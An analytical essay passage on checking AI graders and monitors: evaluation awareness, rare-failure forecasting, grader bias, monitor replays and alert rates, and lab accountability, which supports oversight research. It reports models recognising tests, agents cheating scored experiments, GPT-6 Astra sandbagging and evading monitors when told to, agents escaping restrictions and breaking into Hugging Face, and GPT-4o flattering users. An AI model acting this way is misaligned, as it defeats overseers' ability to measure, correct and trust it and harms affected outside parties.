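Both results show what models can do when asked directly. They don't show that a model thinks about tests without being asked, or that it acts differently when it does, though there is some evidence of both. Williams and colleagues monitored GPT-5.2's written reasoning and found that the model said it was being tested in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by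 researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined several models and found that test prompts could be told apart from real ones by each model's internal activity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar for every evaluation except one on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The report warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

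These studies mostly concern models that answer users or carry out tasks, rather than graders and monitors. A grader's test should be easier to disguise, because a developer can present a test case in exactly the same form as a real one. However, the grader may still recognize a test from its text, especially if someone has planted a clumsy error in it.

Monitors that watch for rare and serious events are harder to test without their noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A capable model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details. A monitor reading a transcript in which another model tries to escape could presumably suspect a test too.

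### Tests built from real records

Developers can remove most of the artificial signs by building tests from records of real use. Williams and colleagues describe a way of doing this for a model that is about to replace an older one:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the older model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use AI graders with fixed instructions to measure how common each kind is.
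4. If the company releases the new model, run the same measurement on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The simulation also predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 comparisons where OpenAI's difficult cases did little better than chance. Its estimates of misbehaviour rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

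For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They also greatly underestimated how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had carried out a search. The forecast was 1.7 in every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

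Developers could test a grader in a similar way by giving it a random sample of the answers that an earlier grader scored. This should be simpler than simulating a conversation, because the grader only has to read a finished record. The records go out of date as training changes the model's answers, so a developer would have to take a new sample every few days, or whenever the model's behaviour had shifted noticeably.

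Testing monitors requires longer records, in which an agent may use tools hundreds of times. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and examples of past responses.

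Outsiders rarely have records of this kind. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, argue that governments and independent researchers also need ways to test models under realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. To test a grader this way, outsiders would probably need access to the developer's training records, because public chats are a poor substitute for the answers a grader scores.

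### Who checks the answer key?

A test built from real records has no planted errors, so someone has to decide what the right judgements are. As in the screening of raters, mistakes in the answer key make correct judgements look wrong. Experts can recheck cases where they and the grader disagree, but they will miss cases where both made the same mistake. An error rate of 0.01% is meaningful only if the answer key has a lower error rate.

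Software engineers faced this problem long ago. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and noted that faster, cheaper computers had made very large tests feasible. Doubt had therefore shifted to other questions, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the source of the correct answers.

Using another AI grader as the answer key costs little but can conceal errors. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label both the simulated and real conversations. If GPT-5 missed a kind of deception in both, the forecast would match the measured rate, and both would be too low. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier reports, so there was some reason to trust the labels. But a close match between forecast and measurement mainly shows that the simulation was realistic, just as agreement between raters mainly shows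 that they judge alike.

### Forecasting errors too rare to appear in the test

Even a very large test will miss some rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such failures from cases in which the model nearly fails.

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test question, the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way. This might be practically zero on most questions, 1% on a few and 5% on one. Questions with unusually high probabilities account for much of the risk, and the highest probability tends to rise as the sample grows. They transform each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For the riskiest questions, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions.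 They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of questions.

In a simplified version with two points, suppose that one test question in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 5%. These probabilities correspond to scores of −1.53 and −1.10, so the score rises by 0.43 each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Extending the line through these points gives a failure probability of about 14% for the worst question in 10,000 and about 28% for the worst in 100,000. A developer could therefore expect a serious weakness in use even if the model gave hardly any bad answers in the test.

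The forecasts were reasonably good but far from precise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, their estimates for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They tested the method on up to 1,000 times as many questions as the initial sample contained, which is still far fewer than a popular model receives.

The method could in principle apply to graders. The developer would run each test case 100 times, find the cases that the grader sometimes gets wrong, and forecast how bad the worst case in ten million would be. The forecast assumes that the test and real cases come from the same source, so it cannot account for a kind of answer that was absent from the test and became common later because the grader rewarded it.

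### Checking samples during training

A developer can keep checking the AI grader after training begins by having people re-score a random sample of the answers it has graded. The grader cannot detect which answers will be checked, because people select them after it has scored them. The sample also reflects any changes in the model's answers during training.

Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 0.01% of a grader's scores are wrong, people would have to check about 30,000 scores for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At 3,000 a week, this would take ten weeks, and they would have to start again whenever someone changed the grader.

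It is better to check more of the cases where an error is likely or would do the most harm. In the invented example, a simple program can identify every answer that alters a test. Suppose these make up 1% of the two million answers scored in a week, or 20,000. If people check 3,000 of them at random and find no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate among these answers is 0.1%, or 20 wrong scores. An ordinary random sample would have to contain 300,000 answers to include as many that alter a test. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, then correcting the overall estimate so that it is not too high.

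Live checks may catch wrong scores only after the model has learned from them. A developer can limit the damage by checking often and saving copies of the model, then going back to a copy made before the model learned from those scores.

### Failure rates that no test can demonstrate

An error rate of 0.01% would be far too high for some supervisors. If a monitor watches for a model trying to escape from the company's computers, missing one attempt might be enough to let the model out. Aviation engineers have tried to demonstrate much lower failure rates and found that testing alone cannot do it.

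In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at the same time, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

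Butler and Finelli allow one theoretical exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it had to handle one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the 114 years would shrink to 16 days on a single copy. They caution that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. An AI grader can also work through a test much faster than a person, but its inputs are not rare, because it makes millions of judgements in use. To show that its error rate is at most one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion independent cases and a trustworthy answer to each.

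Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about systems that have worked perfectly so far. If an observer has no other reason for confidence, a period without failure gives only a 50% chance of another failure-free period of the same length. Their formula gives a grader that has judged 30,000 independent cases correctly a 50% chance of getting the next 30,000 right, but only a 0.3% chance of making no mistakes in the next ten million.

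Other evidence can raise these odds, such as a good record for similar systems or a proof that part of the design is correct. Littlewood and Strigini show that adding such evidence to a flawless test helps, but usually not enough to close the gap of several orders of magnitude. Developers of AI supervisors have less of this evidence, because each new model differs from the last in ways that nobody fully understands.

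There is no fixed failure rate below which testing becomes useless. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had proposed such a limit, and said that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. If a developer cannot show that a monitor is reliable enough, they would have the developer either accept the remaining risk openly, as a political and social decision, or not use the system.

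## How well do AI graders and monitors perform when they are checked?

AI graders agree with qualified experts about as often as the experts agree with each other on some tasks, but on others their rankings are almost unrelated to the experts'. Outsiders know much less about monitors, because developers usually publish how often a monitor raised an alert but seldom how much misconduct it missed.

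### Comparing a grader with experts

To validate a grader, a developer needs outputs that experts have judged, ideally without seeing the grader's scores. *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, did this on a small budget. The researchers drew 96 essays at random from a set of 192 and hired two expert English tutors. Both tutors rated the same 24 essays, which showed how far they agreed, and each rated another 36 alone. The researchers then compared the model's scores with the tutors'.

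Disagreement among experts limits how often any grader can agree with them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of AI-generated research directions, five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the grader, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts will agree in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), and even a perfect grader will agree with an individual expert in only 70%, so a score of 68% is close to the maximum. With only ten pairs, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model judged better than the experts, and its true rate of agreement could be barely above the 50% expected by chance.

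Averaging the experts' scores can also make a grader look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts rated 60 cases on three qualities. The experts' kappa with each other (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.80 on the easiest quality and 0.40 on the hardest. On the hardest, two model graders reached 0.63 and 0.65 when compared with the experts' average. The study warns that this doesn't show the models outperformed the experts, because averaging removes each expert's quirks and makes the target easier to match.

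### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which mistakes a grader makes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to legal questions, compares a model's grades of GPT-4o's answers with human grades. The table gives the study's results per 1,000 answers, where a hit is a wrong answer that the grader rejects.

| | Wrong, according to people | Right, according to people |
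|---|---|---|
| Grader rejects the answer | 271 hits | 108 false alarms |
| Grader accepts the answer | 9 misses | 612 correct passes |

The grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers (kappa 0.74). It accepted only 3% of the wrong answers (9 of 280) but rejected 15% of the right ones (108 of 720). Some of the rejected answers were accurate but left out detail. A developer that trained a model with this grader would rarely reward a wrong answer, but would probably teach the model to say more than the question required. Two of the study's authors did the human grading. They weren't legal experts, but they had the official answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

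The same error rates would be a much bigger problem if wrong answers were rare. If only 1,000 of 100,000 answers were wrong, the grader would catch about 968 of them but also reject 14,850 good answers, so only 6% of its rejections would be correct. The problem is extreme for monitors because serious misconduct is rare. If staff spend much of their time dismissing false alarms, the developer will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and it will then miss more misconduct.

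### Results from law, medicine and shipping

Early results were encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that strong model graders agreed with human preferences on general chat over 80% of the time, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). More recent studies of graders on specialist work have had mixed results.

In *BenGER* (2026), a study of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions that human reviewers had also graded blind. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. The researchers then used grades from the task's creator in a stricter test of whether the model could replace an expert. The model passed this test on human-written solutions but failed it on AI-written ones. The correlation for grades on whether the legal result was correct fell from 0.76 for human-written solutions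 to 0.62 for AI-written ones.

This result is awkward for developers because graders used in training read AI-written answers, and a grader that does well on human exam scripts may be noticeably worse at grading those. However, the stricter test relied on one expert's grades, so part of the failure may reflect that expert's views.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared AI systems' answers head to head, and leading models then repeated the evaluation. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best but ranked the others differently. The study measured how closely the rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

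| Grader | Average tau with specialists | Share of pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| Several models combined | −0.067 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

The models also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did. Exaggerated margins could do separate harm in training if the developer uses the size of a win as well as which side won.

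Two other studies describe their graders as reliable on weaker evidence. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a study of AI-written appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. On a yes-or-no style of prediction, the grader's kappa with the experts was 0.452, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On qualities of the writing, the correlations ranged from 0.77 for consistency with the verdict to 0.45 for consistency with the facts, the quality on which a court would least tolerate mistakes.

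*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) reports that two experts accepted 74% and 71% of an AI grader's verdicts on answers about the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. The confidence intervals suggest a sample of 100. The experts reviewed the grader's verdicts instead of grading the answers themselves, which is quicker but may make people more inclined to accept a plausible verdict. They mostly agreed with each other on whether a score was valid (kappa 0.79) but hardly at all on whether the grader's explanation was good (kappa 0.12), which is discouraging for a developer that plans to check its grader by reading the explanations.

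### Testing for bias

A grader can agree well with experts overall and still have a systematic bias that training would exploit. Position bias, a preference for the first or second answer, is the easiest to detect because the developer can swap the order of each pair, as with human raters. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoided this bias by having the grader score each answer in a separate prompt.

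A developer can test a grader for bias towards long answers by padding some answers with sentences that add nothing and checking whether their scores rise. Comparing the grader with experts is less reliable, because people also tend to prefer long answers. *AppellateGen* cites concern about wordiness as a reason for its expert review, but high agreement between the grader and the experts could mean that they shared the bias.

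Checking whether a grader favours its own model family requires expert judgments, because that family's answers may really be better. Suppose experts and a grader each judge 400 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the grader's family and one from a rival. If the experts prefer the family's answer in 200 pairs and the grader prefers it in 260, the grader favours its own family by 15 percentage points more than the experts do. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* found notable self-preference in GPT-5.5, particularly in its ratings of accuracy and clinical usefulness.

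Using a grader from another company may not be enough to remove the preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* summarises research that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, as well as to which model family wrote it. Models from different companies share much of their training text, so the same phrasing may be familiar to a rival's grader. Combining several graders has had mixed results. One study in that summary found that a panel of small models from different families agreed with human raters more closely than one large model did, but the combined models in the clinical study did worse than two of the individual models in the table above.

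Repeating a test does not reveal these biases. The same summary describes two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

### OpenAI's replay test of a monitor

Checking a monitor is harder because real misconduct is scarce and experts may need hours to read a single session. Developers can use past incidents instead. In 2026 OpenAI suspended internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, after the model repeatedly found ways around its restrictions. Some steps looked harmless individually, so the company built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause it.

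OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the test that followed. The company recreated "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misconduct and that everything they missed was of low severity. The company gives no counts and does not say who judged the severity.

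Even a small replay can show that a monitor catches known misconduct that earlier controls let through, and one bad miss is enough to reveal a serious gap. But a small replay cannot establish that the miss rate is low. If the monitor caught all 20 cases of serious misconduct in a replay, its true miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The cases also favoured the monitor. OpenAI designed the new safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, so the result is weak evidence of how well they catch unfamiliar misconduct. The set could not include incidents that nobody had noticed. Because the model had misbehaved in every case, the replay was also a poor measure of false alarms. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the safeguards to interrupt users less. Each adjustment could lower the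 hit rate, so the company would need to repeat the test each time.

As OpenAI acknowledges, the model may also act differently when a situation is replayed. If a session ends without an alert, someone has to read it to find out whether the monitor missed something or the model behaved well. A developer could avoid this by giving the monitor recordings of the original sessions. The developer could also add ordinary sessions to measure false alarms and hold back some incidents from the monitor's designers. Recordings would not show how the model reacts when the monitor interrupts it, so both kinds of test are useful.

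OpenAI's severity ratings also need checking, because an outside reviewer might have rated some of the misses more severely. In one miss that OpenAI classed as minor, the model tried to reach other employees' computing resources without good reason. In another, it issued a destructive command that failed to run. Neither attempt had serious consequences, but a monitor is supposed to stop an attempt before its outcome is known.

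### How often Anthropic's monitors raise alerts

Anthropic has published figures on a much larger scale, but they count what its monitoring system blocks and flags. A monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents working on the company's main internal platform before the action takes effect. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. The monitoring system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

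A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most misconduct. To find out which, Anthropic could plant known misconduct and measure how much of it the monitor catches. It could also have people read a random sample of the 99,950 flagged transcripts that never reach a reviewer. The 50 that people do read are the ones the system ranks highest, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

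### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI systems filled almost every supervisory role in an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to design training methods that correct a model's misbehaviour. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluation program used three to five public tests to score how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. A method scored zero if it failed to improve on any one of the tests.

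The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the methods did more than exploit the tests they were optimised for.

The comparison with people is weaker. The team recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every score, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

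They also point out that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with some random error, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that its agents closed with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic itself reports that Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

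The experiment also shows how a check can miss what it was meant to catch. The team rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, which it tested with questions on academic subjects, mathematics and following instructions. Instruction-following got worse with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed, because samples of 200 to 300 questions were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged. Anthropic's summary overstates the result by saying that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities".

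Claude models also checked the agents for cheating, first by reading each method's code before it ran and later by searching the full records, including the agents' written reasoning. The search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. The count is a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning. The company says this might not be true of future models.

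### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI reported such a change a month later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and says it holds for most output lengths.

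These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide what it was doing. The company says that in its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. Still, it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

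Lower monitorability makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misconduct. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40. Flags would have halved, but misconduct would have fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its written reasoning, so the real drop in detection may be much smaller than in this example. To find out, the company would have to measure the share of misconduct its monitors catch for each model.

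### Who validates the validator?

Measuring a hit rate accurately requires correct labels. Chen and colleagues checked the labels in the public tests they used by reading about 25 examples from each, and found no errors. This is more care than many researchers take, but finding no errors in 25 examples is still compatible with up to 11% of a test's labels being wrong. At that rate, a test of 200 examples would have more than 20 wrong labels.

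Automatic scoring can also be wrong in ways that only a person notices. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. METR's initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the task or the scorer, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for such problems every time they run an assessment, and lists wrong reference answers among the standard risks.

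A check is harder to trust when the developer's own models carry it out. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version. Those scores came from Petri, an automated audit in which an auditor model invents difficult situations for the model being tested and a judge scores that model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. If Claude models overlook the same kind of misconduct, training could leave it in place and the audit would not reveal it. The result would be more convincing if the judge came from another company and people checked a sample of its verdicts.

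Anthropic's index of research automation has a similar weakness. The finding that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, as the company acknowledges. The scale comes from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, but the models decide where each task belongs on it. They might give Claude too much credit for work in a familiar style, or too little if people's instructions are easier to find in the records than the agents' decisions.

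Replacing Claude's ratings with staff opinions could substitute one unvalidated measure for another. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the company's model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

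Outsiders could rate a random sample of the tasks from the original records before seeing Claude's ratings, with at least two people rating each task to measure how closely they agree. They would need access to internal work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees', which should be enough.

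## Who inside the company answers for a training decision?

A monitor is useful only if someone acts on its alerts. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, answers for the release of a model. It is much harder to find out who answers for decisions during training and testing. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff investigated an alert about OpenAI's agents and let the evaluation continue. About two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run after the most serious kind of alert unless they can show it was a false alarm.

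### OpenAI's chain of decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which judges whether the model has reached the High level or the more dangerous Critical level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including how much of the remaining risk to accept.

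The group depends heavily on the person it advises. Leadership appoints the chair and members to renewable one-year terms, so it can decline to reappoint someone who keeps recommending delay. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This at least makes responsibility clear, because the chief executive can't say that a committee prevented him from acting.

Only the board can overrule him, which it may do "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it formally promised that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025). Kolter declined to say at the time whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore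 can't check whether the committee has used its powers well.

OpenAI promises to record the reports the advisory group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasons. Employees can ask for a summary, with some exceptions for sensitive information. The company also publishes its reasoning for major releases. It makes no specific promise to record why leadership rejects the group's advice, although those cases would show most clearly whether the advice matters.

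Most training decisions don't go through this process. It covers models that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and unfinished models that the company forecasts could pose a severe risk. The change to the AI grader in the invented example would not qualify, so probably no one would judge it after the colleague who read only a summary.

The framework's rule for stopping development applies to a whole model. If a model becomes Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework also provides for on-call security staff, but it does not specify when they must stop an individual run that goes wrong at night. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority because it preferred to keep attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses.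 Such attacks can improve the safeguards, but a drill also tests how people respond to an alarm, as simulator exercises do for reactor operators.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to inform the board before going ahead, and also had to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without shares in the company that elects some of its directors. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and the policy called for a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer. A second named decision-maker is useful, but the first two officers were co-founders of Anthropic, so they had a large stake in its success.

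In February 2026, Anthropic softened its commitment to pause development if a model had certain capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In August it said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was a bold claim, because Anthropic had already found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

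In November, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, and he is publicly answerable for it. No incident or firm commitment appears to have required the delay, so its length seems to depend largely on his judgement.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes committees responsible for these decisions. Its February 2025 framework assigned one or more safety councils to approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level, and it named no individual who had to sign. Google DeepMind (2025) later added more detail on how it assesses risks, including an explicit decision on whether they are acceptable. In April 2026 it added more capability levels to track. These changes clarify what the company looks for, but naming a responsible individual would tell outsiders more about who answers for a training run.

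### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face break-in shows that people inside the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before it happened. The dates below come from coverage of the report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

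| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Apparently did not alert the leaders responsible for safety and security |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
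| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, followed by evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | OpenAI took responsibility publicly on 21 July |

The main attack began on 8 July, 11 days after the on-call staff made their decision, and peaked between 11 and 13 July. The security tool had worked on 27 June, and the responders had found the source of the activity, but people then misjudged how serious it was.

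OpenAI does not appear to have published the on-call staff's reasons. If nobody had told them about the sightings in May, they may have thought this was an isolated oddity. They may also have considered an evaluation less risky than other work. The company later said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it regarded as the riskiest areas. Either explanation would put much of the responsibility on managers, who decide what gets monitored and how teams share information.

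In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This is fair, but part of the problem was visible at the time. The June alert led to the same message board that a team had noticed a month before. If both groups had written to a shared incident log, the second could have found the first group's entry by searching it.

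It is harder to say how badly the on-call staff judged the alert itself. If they reviewed 300 similar alerts that month and were right to let 299 runs continue, they made one serious mistake in a sensible routine. Letting the run continue looks much worse if they had never seen such an alert. Outsiders could tell which was the case only if OpenAI published the number of comparable alerts and what staff did about each.

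Outside investigators did not settle this question. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises to understand independently how the models behaved. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sightings in May. It includes the day of the June alert, but they studied the agents' conduct, not the staff's.

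OpenAI's own review had a wider scope. OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers were taking part and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The advisers included the security company CrowdStrike, which helped confirm what the models had done. But the published report focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the human decisions.

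As far as is known, OpenAI has not publicly said who was responsible for either decision. Naming a junior engineer who happened to be on call would be unfair and would discourage others from reporting mistakes. The company could instead publish which role had the authority to stop the evaluation, what instructions that person had, and which executive approved them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

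A year before staff underestimated a warning in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI overrode one when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI soon published its own explanation of what went wrong. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals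 from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The testers were competent enough to notice a problem but had no authority to delay the release. Their doubts were vague, while the user trial produced numbers. A manager who delays a popular product because a few colleagues feel uneasy would struggle to defend the decision. But the numbers came from the same sort of user approval that had caused the problem in training, so they were poor evidence that the update was safe.

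The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have helped. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that tells millions of people their bad ideas are good can do real harm without coming close to that threshold. The version of the framework that applied to this update was ten days old, and it had moved persuasion from the framework to other policies.

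OpenAI said afterwards that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would let problems with behaviour block a launch even if the metrics looked good. This gives testers more influence, though a manager still has to decide how much unease is enough to stop a launch. To help managers decide, a developer could have every tester write down a recommendation before anyone sees the user ratings, and later compare those recommendations with what happened. After 20 or 30 launches, the developer would have some evidence about which testers' doubts to take seriously.

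### The 2026 pauses

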